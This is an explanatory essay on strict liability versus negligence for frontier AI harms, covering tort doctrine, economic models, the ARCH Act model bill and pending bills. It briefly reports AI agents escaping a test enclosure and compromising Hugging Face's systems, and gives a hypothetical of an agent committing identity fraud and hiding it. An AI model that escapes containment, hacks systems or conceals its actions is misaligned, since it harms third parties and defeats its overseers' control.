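# Strict liability for frontier AI harms: how to design it and how to judge whether it works

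## What liability law does now and what strict liability would change

Under tort law, an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. In the United States today, that person usually has to prove carelessness. Strict liability for frontier AI harms is a proposal to make the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier developers") pay for certain harms their models cause, whether or not the companies were careless. Courts have long applied the same rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

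Supporters of strict liability are concerned about large disasters. Someone might build a biological weapon with a model's help, or use a model to shut down a city's power grid. A model might also cause damage without being asked to. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped their test enclosure in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, sets the threshold of catastrophe at 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

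### How a tort claim works

A person who sues over someone else's carelessness must prove four things. If a driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist, the cyclist must first show that the driver owed other road users a duty of reasonable care, and second that reading the message breached that duty. Third, the breach must have caused the collision, which it did if a driver watching the road would have braked. Fourth, the cyclist must have suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate, such as a broken leg, a ruined bicycle or lost wages. The claim fails if any of these is missing, so a driver who texts but hits nobody is not liable in tort.

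The cyclist's claim is one of negligence, which is liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil writes that in a case about an SUV accident, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else on the road. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining the precautions around a model but not the decision to train or release it.

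Under strict liability the plaintiff no longer has to prove a breach. Someone who keeps a pet tiger pays when it mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was the best on the market. The neighbour must still prove that the tiger caused the injury and what the injury cost.

Courts reserve strict liability for exceptional cases, such as abnormally dangerous activities, which stay highly risky even when people carry them out carefully. Blasting is the standard example. A demolition firm must pay when flying rubble injures a passer-by, even if it followed every rule. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a court deciding whether an activity belongs in this class weighs the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is in the community and its value to society.

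Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products, developed partly because injured people struggled to prove what the manufacturer had done wrong. In a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottler, brought by a waitress after a soda bottle exploded in her hand, a California judge wrote that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which lawyers often call strict, as a mix of standards that don't require fault and standards close to negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state.

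All of these claims normally lead to compensatory damages, a sum meant to put the victim back in the position she was in before the harm. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. They ordinarily reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, so a victim usually can't recover them from a defendant who took care. But a landlord who hides a boiler's carbon monoxide leak to avoid the repair bill may owe the tenants punitive damages as well as compensation.

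### Deterrence, compensation and accountability

People who favour liability for AI companies have different goals, and a law that serves one goal well may do little for another.

Economists see liability mainly as a deterrent. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out, and a company has little financial reason to reduce a danger if others bear the cost. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage, all of it to outsiders. A $100 million precaution would halve that chance, cutting the expected damage (probability multiplied by size) from $500 million to $250 million, so society would gain from it. A developer that will never pay for the disaster would spend the $100 million and get nothing back. If the developer must pay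 for whatever damage occurs, the precaution saves it an expected $250 million.

Liability here works as a price, so no official has to identify the precaution or order the company to take it. This appeals to Weil because developers know their own systems far better than regulators do. The figures are invented, and the calculation works this neatly only because the company could pay the $50 billion.

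Compensation is a separate aim from deterrence. A fine of the right size, paid to the treasury, would deter just as well but leave the victims with nothing, while a public fund could pay the victims in full without changing the developer's incentives. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents, makes it easier for victims to recover damages but caps what a power plant's operator can owe. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if compensation is the main aim, because the operator doesn't pay for damage beyond the cap and so has no reason to take further care.

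Victims may also want accountability, however much they are paid. They may want a court to establish publicly who was responsible, and want that party to answer to them. Strict liability only partly meets this wish, since the plaintiff can win without a finding that the company did wrong. Its defenders can reply that anyone who imposes a grave danger on others for profit should answer for the results, even if they were careful. The findings in Tsalidis's model bill tend to support this view, since they attribute every catastrophic harm by a model to decisions of the people who designed, trained and released it.

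Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, mostly sets aside justice between the parties in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan reasons that preventing a biological catastrophe plausibly matters far more than fairness between two litigants, and that people disagree about when fairness requires fault for liability. That seems right for a pandemic, but it is a less satisfying answer to people who object to impunity as such, and they provide some of the political support for these laws.

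### The law on AI harm today

In the United States, harm caused by an AI model falls mostly under state tort law, which judges have largely made case by case. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Under negligence law, a developer owes a duty of care to everyone its work foreseeably endangers, including people who have never used its products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company may well be liable under existing law. If it had also violated a safety statute or fallen short of standard industry practice, courts would treat the lapse as strong evidence of carelessness.

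A developer that follows standard industry practice is a harder case. Weil describes a company that does all the usual training and testing before release. A user then gets around the safeguards and runs an enormous internet scam. The company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), the advocacy group behind the model bill, argues that proving carelessness is an impossible burden because the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies' laboratories. Ramakrishnan considers the burden less severe. When a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the behaviour is so egregious that the family can probably obtain enough evidence during the lawsuit to get before a jury. But gathering that evidence costs money and the outcome is uncertain, which lowers the settlements victims can expect and may keep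 some from suing. Ramakrishnan would therefore keep negligence but let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. Both positions are predictions, because courts have only begun to hear cases about general-purpose models.

Negligence law has another gap, which better evidence would not close. Courts impose a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan notes that a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer.

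Product liability might help that customer, but its application to AI is contested. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that the usual answer was that software is a product only when it comes inside a physical one. Since then, a federal court in Florida has let a product claim against a chatbot maker go forward. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents the case as part of a trend, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, introduced in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would bring frontier developers under the states' product liability laws. Even if AI clearly counted as a product, some harms could fall outside these laws, because product liability generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, and a model can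 do harm while its developer is using it internally or after a thief has copied it.

The remaining option, the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, could conceivably cover frontier AI development, since only a handful of firms engage in it and the risks may turn out to be unusually large. Van der Merwe and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. Courts hesitate to add to the list of such activities, and they typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its possession. Unlike a blaster using dynamite, a developer that has let others download its model no longer possesses the copies they use, so a court that followed the old cases could easily decline to hold it strictly liable.

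A statute can remove both obstacles by declaring the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and Tsalidis's bill does so. The change would matter most if the developer in the example followed its industry's best practice and the disaster happened anyway. Today the victims would probably lose in court. Under strict liability they would have to prove only that the model caused the harm and what the harm was, and the developer would know this when deciding whether to release the model.

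### From a law article to bills in Congress

The current proposal goes back to Weil's January 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil started from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims, which means an ordinary lawsuit afterwards could not recover the damages. Weil proposed collecting part of them early, through punitive damages in smaller accidents that reveal a much larger danger, and making those punitive damages available even without malice or recklessness. Weil also considered compulsory insurance and strict liability for advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. A law review is due to publish the paper in 2027 under a new title.

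Later in 2024, when California was debating a bill on frontier AI, Anthropic told legislators that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It proposed holding a company liable if its safety plan fell short of best practice and that shortfall contributed to a catastrophe. Weil replied that best practice may not be good enough in a field whose problems remain unsolved. Supporters of fault-based and strict liability still disagree along roughly these lines.

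Recent proposals would either limit or expand AI developers' liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts liability, the stick, with immunity, the carrot for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report. Five months later, the Future of Life Institute released a model bill that adopts Weil's proposal for strict liability but not for punitive damages.

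In Congress the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create product liability claims in federal law, some of them strict, as National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) sets out. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg analyses in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, also includes strict liability. Three more proposals came in the autumn of 2026, after the summer's escapes by AI agents:

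- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from the following week, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
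- The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined on 19 November, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call its liability rules ambitious.

Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

### The choices a drafter faces

Anyone writing such a law first has to choose between strict liability and negligence with reforms of the kind Ramakrishnan suggests. They then have to decide whether the law covers only the developer or also the businesses that adapt and deploy its models, and whether it applies to every injury or only to catastrophes. Whatever they decide, victims will still have to prove that a particular model caused their loss, so the law needs rules on causation and on the records that developers must keep.

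If the disaster in the example did $1 trillion of damage instead of $50 billion, the developer could pay at most a tenth of it, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to take the rest into account. A drafter can try to compensate by raising the damages in smaller accidents, as Weil proposes, or by requiring insurance, minimum assets or payments into a shared fund before a model is released. The law may also have to rely partly on a regulator, who can act before anyone is hurt. All of these measures cost money, and a company with $100 billion can bear costs that would bankrupt a start-up, so the drafter must decide how much protection from competition to accept for the largest firms. The drafter must also decide whether payment is enough, or whether a company that can treat damages as a business expense should have to answer for a disaster in some other way.

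## Choosing between strict liability and negligence

Economists compare the two rules by separating how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) built a mathematical model on this distinction, calling the first the care level and the second the activity level. For a motorist, the care level covers speed and attention to the road, and the activity level is the number of miles driven. Shavell judges each rule by what people gain from the activity, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. He leaves out the cost of running the courts and assumes that judges can tell whether someone took due care.

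Under negligence, a motorist who takes due care never pays damages, so motorists take due care. But driving more doesn't expose careful motorists to damages, even though each extra mile puts pedestrians in some danger, so they take trips they barely value. Under strict liability, they pay for the pedestrians they hit, however careful they were. They take the same care as before, because it reduces the damages they can expect to pay, and they make only the trips that are worth more to them than the injuries they can expect to cause.

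The choice between strict liability and negligence affects what a business charges. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers pay nothing for the pedestrians they injure, so fares stay low, people take more taxis and more pedestrians get hurt. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected cost of the injuries. The choice of rule matters less when the victims are customers who understand the danger. Diners who know how often restaurant food makes people ill will consider that risk when deciding whether to buy a meal. Pedestrians have no such influence over taxi businesses. Weil (2025) makes the same point about AI in *The case for AI liability*, arguing that dissatisfied users can switch to another developer but bystanders have no market leverage.

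Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too, which complicates the case for strict liability. If drivers must pay for every injury to a careful pedestrian, pedestrians have no reason to walk less along busy roads. Shavell proves that no rule based on the harm done and the care each side took can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is therefore the better rule when restraining the people who create the danger matters more than restraining the potential victims. That seems true of an engineered pandemic, which most victims could do little to escape. A hospital can do more to protect itself from hackers, such as installing security updates, but a strict liability law can keep the usual defence that reduces or bars payment to careless victims.

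### One release under both rules

Suppose the developer with $100 billion of assets now faces a smaller disaster that would do $20 billion of damage to outsiders. The chance is still 1%, and an $80 million precaution would halve it. The precaution would cut expected damage from $200 million to $100 million, so it is worth its cost.

Both rules lead the developer to take the $80 million precaution. Economists usually state the negligence test as the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, which requires a company to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Under this test, a developer that skipped the precaution would be negligent and face $200 million in expected damages, while one that took it would owe no damages. Under strict liability, the developer would take the precaution because spending $80 million cuts its expected damages by $100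 million.

The two rules give the developer different incentives when it decides whether to release the model. Suppose the release would earn the developer $60 million after all its costs, including the precaution, but before any damages. Even with the precaution, the release would cause outsiders an expected $100 million in harm. If nobody else gains from the model, releasing it leaves society $40 million worse off. Under negligence, the developer expects to owe nothing because it has taken due care, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay for the harm and lose $40 million, so it holds the model back.

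The release might also bring $70 million of benefits to people who pay the developer nothing, such as patients who recover sooner because scientists used the model to find a treatment. It would then be worth $30 million to society ($60 million plus $70 million, less $100 million). The developer can't collect the $70 million, so under strict liability it still expects to lose $40 million and holds the model back, and society misses out on the $30 million gain. Under negligence the developer releases the model, and society gets that gain.

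Much of the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan is about which of these cases is more typical of frontier AI and whether courts could tell them apart.

### Precautions that a court cannot see

The calculation so far assumes that a court would know about the $80 million precaution, which favors negligence. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. A new crane would be safer, but the firm may expect that after an accident nobody could prove it had clearly needed one, so under negligence it may keep the old crane. Under strict liability the firm pays for the accident whether or not anyone can prove it should have replaced the crane, so it weighs the price of a new crane against the injuries it would prevent.

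Suppose the AI developer's precaution is three months of research into a kind of test that no other company uses. A court that asks only whether the company followed established practice won't fault it for skipping the research. The developer keeps the $80 million, and outsiders bear another $100 million of expected harm. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) treats this as the normal situation in frontier AI, since nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A company has a reason to discover better practices if it expects to pay for the harm, but not if its only duty is to follow established ones.

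Industry practice is only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may decide that a whole industry was careless. But to prove negligence, the plaintiff would have to name the test the developer should have run and find an expert to testify that it would have worked, which is close to impossible when nobody has done the research. Weil adds that strict liability is easier to apply because the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

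Shavell accepts that strict liability adds little when ordinary care removes most of the danger, and would reserve it for activities that stay dangerous despite it. The Future of Life Institute and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* both put frontier AI in that class, but experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Weil sees this disagreement as a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because a regulator needs some agreement about the risk before it can write a rule, whereas damages depend on the harm that actually occurs.

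This is right about the court, but the developer still has to estimate the risk. Strict liability makes use of the developer's knowledge, but it works poorly if the developer is too optimistic. A developer that sincerely believes the chance of disaster after the precaution is 0.1% rather than 0.5% expects to pay $20 million, so it releases the model for the $60 million.

American courts apply a further test that a statute could drop. Under the current Restatement, an influential summary of tort law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, however risky it is. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder for a court to call their work uncommon. Shavell considers the test a mistake that no other country appears to make. If strict liability is right when only one person in town does something dangerous, it is still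 right when a hundred people do it.

### Whether the release itself can be negligent

In the passages that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil's manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, dated July 2026, makes the bolder claim that negligence "has no purchase" on some AI failures. Weil argues that these failures come from emergent behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court cannot identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. The developer still decided to build or release the model, but Weil regards that decision as a choice of activity level and so outside the court's inquiry.

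Ramakrishnan replies that this gets the law wrong. Releasing a model with a serious remaining risk can be described as too much activity or as a lack of care in releasing models, and the second description is if anything more natural. Courts sometimes fault the decision to go ahead. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

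Ramakrishnan grants that judges dismiss some claims of this kind, partly out of respect for social norms. People accept that others drive for pleasure, but they have not accepted that a company may release a model with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour on the grounds that the behaviour is hard to predict. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done, without distinguishing between care and activity. A company that told a jury it could neither predict nor prevent what its model did, and released it anyway, would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence. OpenAI, for example, answered the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenage user, by arguing that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

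If Ramakrishnan is right about the courts, negligence does as well as strict liability in the first version of the example and better in the second. In the first, the release earns the developer $60 million at an expected cost of $100 million to others. A court that weighed all the costs and benefits would find the release negligent, so the developer would hold the model back under either rule. In the second, outsiders also gain $70 million, so the court would not find the release negligent, but strict liability would still stop it. *The Domain of Torts*, a Columbia Law Review article, supports the prediction about the second version, because it finds that courts weigh an activity's benefits against its expected harm when those benefits are public.

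But the precedents are easier than the case a drafter has to worry about. A drug too harmful for anyone to use is clearly a bad product. The model in the example is useful and profitable, its developer has taken every precaution a court could name, and it carries a 0.5% chance of disaster. To condemn the release, a jury would have to estimate both a risk that experts dispute and the model's value to everyone who might benefit from it. The defences that AI companies have offered so far don't settle the matter either, because companies would also talk about their precautions if Weil were right that courts mainly look at precautions.

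Under negligence, courts will probably find developers liable for reckless releases and clear many marginal ones, although a jury that has just heard from the victims of a $20 billion disaster may be less forgiving. Even a court that weighed the figures perfectly would leave some victims with nothing. If it cleared a release that was worth making on average, the people hurt by it would bear the $20 billion loss themselves, whereas under strict liability the developer would compensate them.

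### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

An English judge gave the traditional defence of strict liability in 1880, arguing that the public is better off without a dangerous machine that doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it causes. This argument works when the owner's earnings reflect the machine's full value. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that frontier AI developers' earnings don't reflect the full value of their systems. A general-purpose technology, like the computer or the internet, is especially likely to benefit people who pay its makers nothing.

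Ramakrishnan uses vaccines as an example. A vaccinated child protects other children, whose parents pay the manufacturer nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks exposure to lawsuits, including strict product liability claims, probably drove some vaccines from the American market or held down production. In 1986 Congress shielded manufacturers from most such suits and created a compensation scheme for injured people, funded by a tax on each dose. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan quotes, writes that the shield revived the market. Research flourished, several new vaccines won approval and prices partly stabilised.

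Weil argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for all the harm it does. This is a good answer to the fear that frontier development would stop, but a weaker one to the worry that developers would withdraw from particular markets. Ramakrishnan points out that some consumer chatbot users have mental health problems, so a company under strict liability might prefer to sell to businesses even if consumers would gain more. Similarly, a medical chatbot may suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and a developer that had to pay for every such error might not offer the service, even if it saved many more patients than it harmed.

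Shavell holds that the right response to outside benefits is, in principle, to combine strict liability with subsidies. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes, on which Congress already spends billions of dollars, and calls an exemption from liability a poorly aimed subsidy. In the example, an exemption is worth $100 million to a developer that has taken the precaution, because that is what it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. An exemption is therefore worth most to the company whose model is most dangerous. A payment of $70 million for the outside benefits would turn the developer's expected loss of $40 million into a gain of $30 million, so the developer would release the model. If there were no outside benefits, the developer would receive no payment and would hold the model back.

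Someone would have to calculate the $70 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could do this well even for cars, and a frontier model has far more uses than a car, many of them unforeseen.

Even with an accurate total, the subsidy would not affect some of the most important decisions, such as how a developer wants its model to respond to each kind of request. Take requests for code that can be used to test a network's defences or to break into it. Suppose that answering them for a year would earn the developer $1 million, save other businesses $10 million and cause $4 million of expected harm, because a few of the people asking are criminals. Answering would therefore bring society a net benefit of $7 million. But a developer that must pay for the harm would lose $3 million by answering, so it would train the model to refuse. The $70 million subsidy would not change this decision,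 because the developer receives it either way. Only a payment tied to these particular answers would help, and it is hard to imagine a government running such a scheme for everything people ask a model to do.

Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if answering was reasonable. Legal bills and mistaken verdicts would still make the developer somewhat too cautious, as Ramakrishnan admits. But if judges in negligence cases think liability would do the community more harm than good, they can dismiss whole categories of claim early by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care.

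This objection is strong against strict liability for every harm an AI model causes, but weaker against a law limited to catastrophes. If the law applies only to events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a developer has no reason to make its model evasive about the safe dose of a painkiller. Developers would mainly make their models more cautious about requests involving pathogens or attacks on infrastructure, where the public may well want more refusals. But that caution would also hinder defenders. Ramakrishnan notes that people who repair software need the same help finding its flaws as people who attack it. Once attackers can get equally capable models elsewhere, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers.

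### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction builds on the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody saw what happened.

Suppose a chatbot tells a psychotic user that he is right to believe his mother is plotting to kill him, and he kills her. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, her family would have to prove what the chatbot did and that it led to her death. They could then win without evidence about how the developer trained or tested the model. The developer could present evidence of its precautions, and the jury would be free to find in its favor. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

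The inference is a fair one because such behaviour is rarely bad luck. Either the developer missed a precaution that would have revealed a serious danger, or it knew of the danger and released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan offers several ways to define a malfunction:

- The model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person had done it.
- It violated a clear expectation of safety that people in general hold.
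- It acted against the developer's own specific intentions.

Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as they once did with "defect" in product cases. The purpose is to distinguish a medical chatbot that invents plainly false information from one that makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis. The rule would help victims only in the first case, so it should do little to discourage useful services.

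Strict liability would also help victims who can't find an expert witness. Many outside specialists in frontier models used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Others depend on the developers for access to their models. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs will sometimes struggle to find a qualified person willing to testify against the developers.

One drawback of making cases easier to win is that plaintiffs' lawyers have less reason to search a company's internal records for proof of carelessness. What they find may embarrass the company or prompt a regulator to act, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays. Ramakrishnan doubts that much would be lost, because lawyers would still have reason to look for evidence of serious wrongdoing, which can bring punitive damages. The complaint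 in the Raine case, for instance, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

Weil helped design a bill with a similar trigger, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through fraudulent emails and hides what it did, so the user could not have noticed. Under the bill, a victim would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. Many torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, so the court would have to presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a person who behaved the same way. The developer could try to rebut that presumption,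 but it could not avoid liability by proving that it had been careful.

Weil and Ramakrishnan, then, nearly agree about clear malfunctions. Ramakrishnan concedes that the objection about outside benefits would mostly not apply to a carefully drawn strict rule for these cases, because a malfunction is good evidence of carelessness. They still disagree about whether a developer should be liable for a disaster that happened even though it took every reasonable precaution.

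The outcome for that developer would depend on the jury. Suppose the $20 billion disaster would be a clear malfunction and juries would hold a careful developer liable half the time. The developer would expect to pay $50 million, so it would release the model for the $60 million, whether or not outsiders gained anything. If juries held it liable 70% of the time, it would expect to pay $70 million and would hold the model back, even if outsiders would have gained from it. The malfunction rule makes it easier for victims to recover damages, but unless juries also consider the model's benefits, it does not separate the releases worth making from those that aren't.

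### What a drafter would have to believe

Someone who chooses strict liability has to believe that considerable danger remains after the precautions a court could identify, and that courts will seldom find that releasing a system was itself negligent. In Weil's view, letting victims bear their losses makes sense only if making developers pay would destroy benefits to others that outweigh the harm prevented, and the government lacks a more precise way to reward those benefits. A drafter could therefore think AI immensely valuable and still favour strict liability, provided developers can charge for most of that value.

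A drafter who chooses negligence needs more confidence that juries will recognise when a release was not worth the risk, and has to expect plaintiffs to find out which precautions the developer skipped. If most future gains in safety will come from research that only the developers can think of, negligence gives them little reason to do it. The case for negligence is stronger if the largest benefits come from millions of ordinary answers that cannot be subsidised. Adding the malfunction rule makes sense if much of the harm will come from behaviour that anyone would recognise as wrong, and if the drafter can accept that some victims of a careful developer will receive no compensation.

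A law can also use different rules for different harms. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* favours a scheme modelled on workers' compensation for some uses of AI, with fixed benefits and no need for a lawsuit, but would leave financial and legal advice to existing law. The arguments above suggest dividing harms by size. For everyday harms, negligence with a malfunction rule avoids much of the pressure on developers to make their models evasive. The case for strict liability is stronger for catastrophes, where the remaining danger matters most and a jury is least able to say which untried precaution would have worked. But a developer is also least likely to be able to pay for a catastrophe, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the better incentive once the damage exceeds the company's assets.

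## Deciding who is liable and for which harms

A law limited to catastrophes must define a catastrophe and identify who pays for one. The Future of Life Institute's seven-page model bill of July 2026, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act, does both. The few companies that train frontier models would pay for the catastrophes those models cause, not the businesses and people who use them. Some clauses would have effects that the drafters probably didn't intend, so a legislature should treat the text as a starting point.

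### Which companies the bill covers

Tsalidis's bill applies to any "frontier AI developer" that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The figure is in brackets, so each state can choose its own. A computing threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how much computing it has used, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the model is. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer that reaches the same capabilities with 10²⁵ operations falls outside the bill however much harm its model does.

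The threshold applies to the company, not to each model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the bill, describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill's definition of a frontier model contains no such requirement. A model qualifies if it can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe. Once a company has completed one very large training run, its smaller models can therefore count too. The catastrophe condition excludes almost nothing in practice, because people will sue only after a disaster has already shown that the model could cause one.

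The definition also covers anyone who controls the developer through day-to-day authority over how it builds, tests or releases models. Passive investors, lenders and individual board members without that authority are exempt. Ramakrishnan notes that several frontier developers work closely with cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Such a partner could own a large stake and supply the computers, yet owe nothing if it left others to run the laboratory. In the running example, victims could reach the developer's $100 billion but not the partner's money. Some exemption makes sense, because few people would invest in a frontier company if they risked everything they owned. But this one also rewards a parent company for keeping its AI laboratory in a separately managed subsidiary.

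The same wording may also cover individuals, because in most statutes a "person" can be a human being, and a chief executive has day-to-day authority over what the company releases. Under a literal reading, the bill could make that executive personally liable for an entire disaster, even one that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A drafter who wants to cover only companies should write "company" instead of "person".

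### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries, property damage and disrupted infrastructure create sudden jumps in liability. A developer owes nothing under the bill if its model destroys $900 million of property, but owes the full amount if the damage is $1.1 billion. People hurt in smaller accidents keep whatever claims they have today, because the bill leaves other law in place.

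The bill's method of counting deaths and injuries is more troublesome. It adds up all those that a developer's models cause in any twelve months, even if they come from separate events. If a company's chatbots caused two deaths a week, the total would reach the threshold of 100 in less than a year, and strict liability would then apply to all of them. The family of someone who died in January might not learn until December whether strict liability applied to that death.

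This weakens one advantage of limiting strict liability to catastrophes, that developers would have no reason to make their models evasive about everyday questions. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, asks how a model might respond to a depressed person, and later uses something he learned to end his own life. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable. Under the bill, however, the lawyer's death could count towards the 100, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users would have a reason to limit what its models say about mental health or medicines. A drafter could avoid most of this by adding up only deaths from a single event or from the same flaw in a model.

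State transparency laws use a lower threshold for deaths and injuries than the ARCH Act. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, developers in California, New York and Illinois must report incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion of damage. They must also report deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. An accident that killed 60 people would be reportable in those states but would not by itself be a catastrophe under the ARCH Act. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI told the magazine that even the reporting laws will cover only the worst and most immediately harmful events. Most smaller accidents that give warning of larger ones would fall below the thresholds of both the state laws and the ARCH Act.

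Three further points need redrafting:

- The bill gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm". Since it defines that harm as a total, such as 100 deaths, no single person can suffer it, and a defendant would be quick to point this out. The right should belong to anyone injured in an event, or series of events, that reaches a threshold.
- It is unclear whether stolen money counts as "damage to property". If an agent emptied bank accounts holding $2 billion, the customers might have to argue that it had disrupted critical infrastructure. Negligence law often gives nothing for purely financial loss, so the gap could matter.
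- A state could apply its law whenever the model was available there, even if the disaster happened elsewhere and hurt none of its residents. Companies would probably argue that the Constitution doesn't let Vermont set the rules for an accident in Texas.

### How developers share the cost

Several companies may have contributed to one model. The bill makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable, including the one that trained the original model, any that substantially fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose) and any that released it for download. Their liability is joint and several, so victims can collect the full damages from any one of them.

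Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second fine-tunes it to run power stations, and the result is a $20 billion disaster. The victims can collect all $20 billion from the first developer, which can then ask a court to divide the cost according to how much each company contributed to the harm. If the court attributes 75% of the harm to the fine-tuning, the second developer owes the first $15 billion. But if the second has only $5 billion left, the first pays $15 billion even though it was responsible for only 25% of the harm. The rule moves the risk of a bankrupt defendant from the victims to the other developers, which gives each developer a reason to care who builds on its models.

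The bill exempts everyone outside the chain from liability. This includes businesses that deploy or adapt a model, resellers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer and share its management. The bill also voids contracts that would make any of them reimburse the developer. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier companies use such contracts to push responsibility onto small businesses that cannot test or repair the models they buy.

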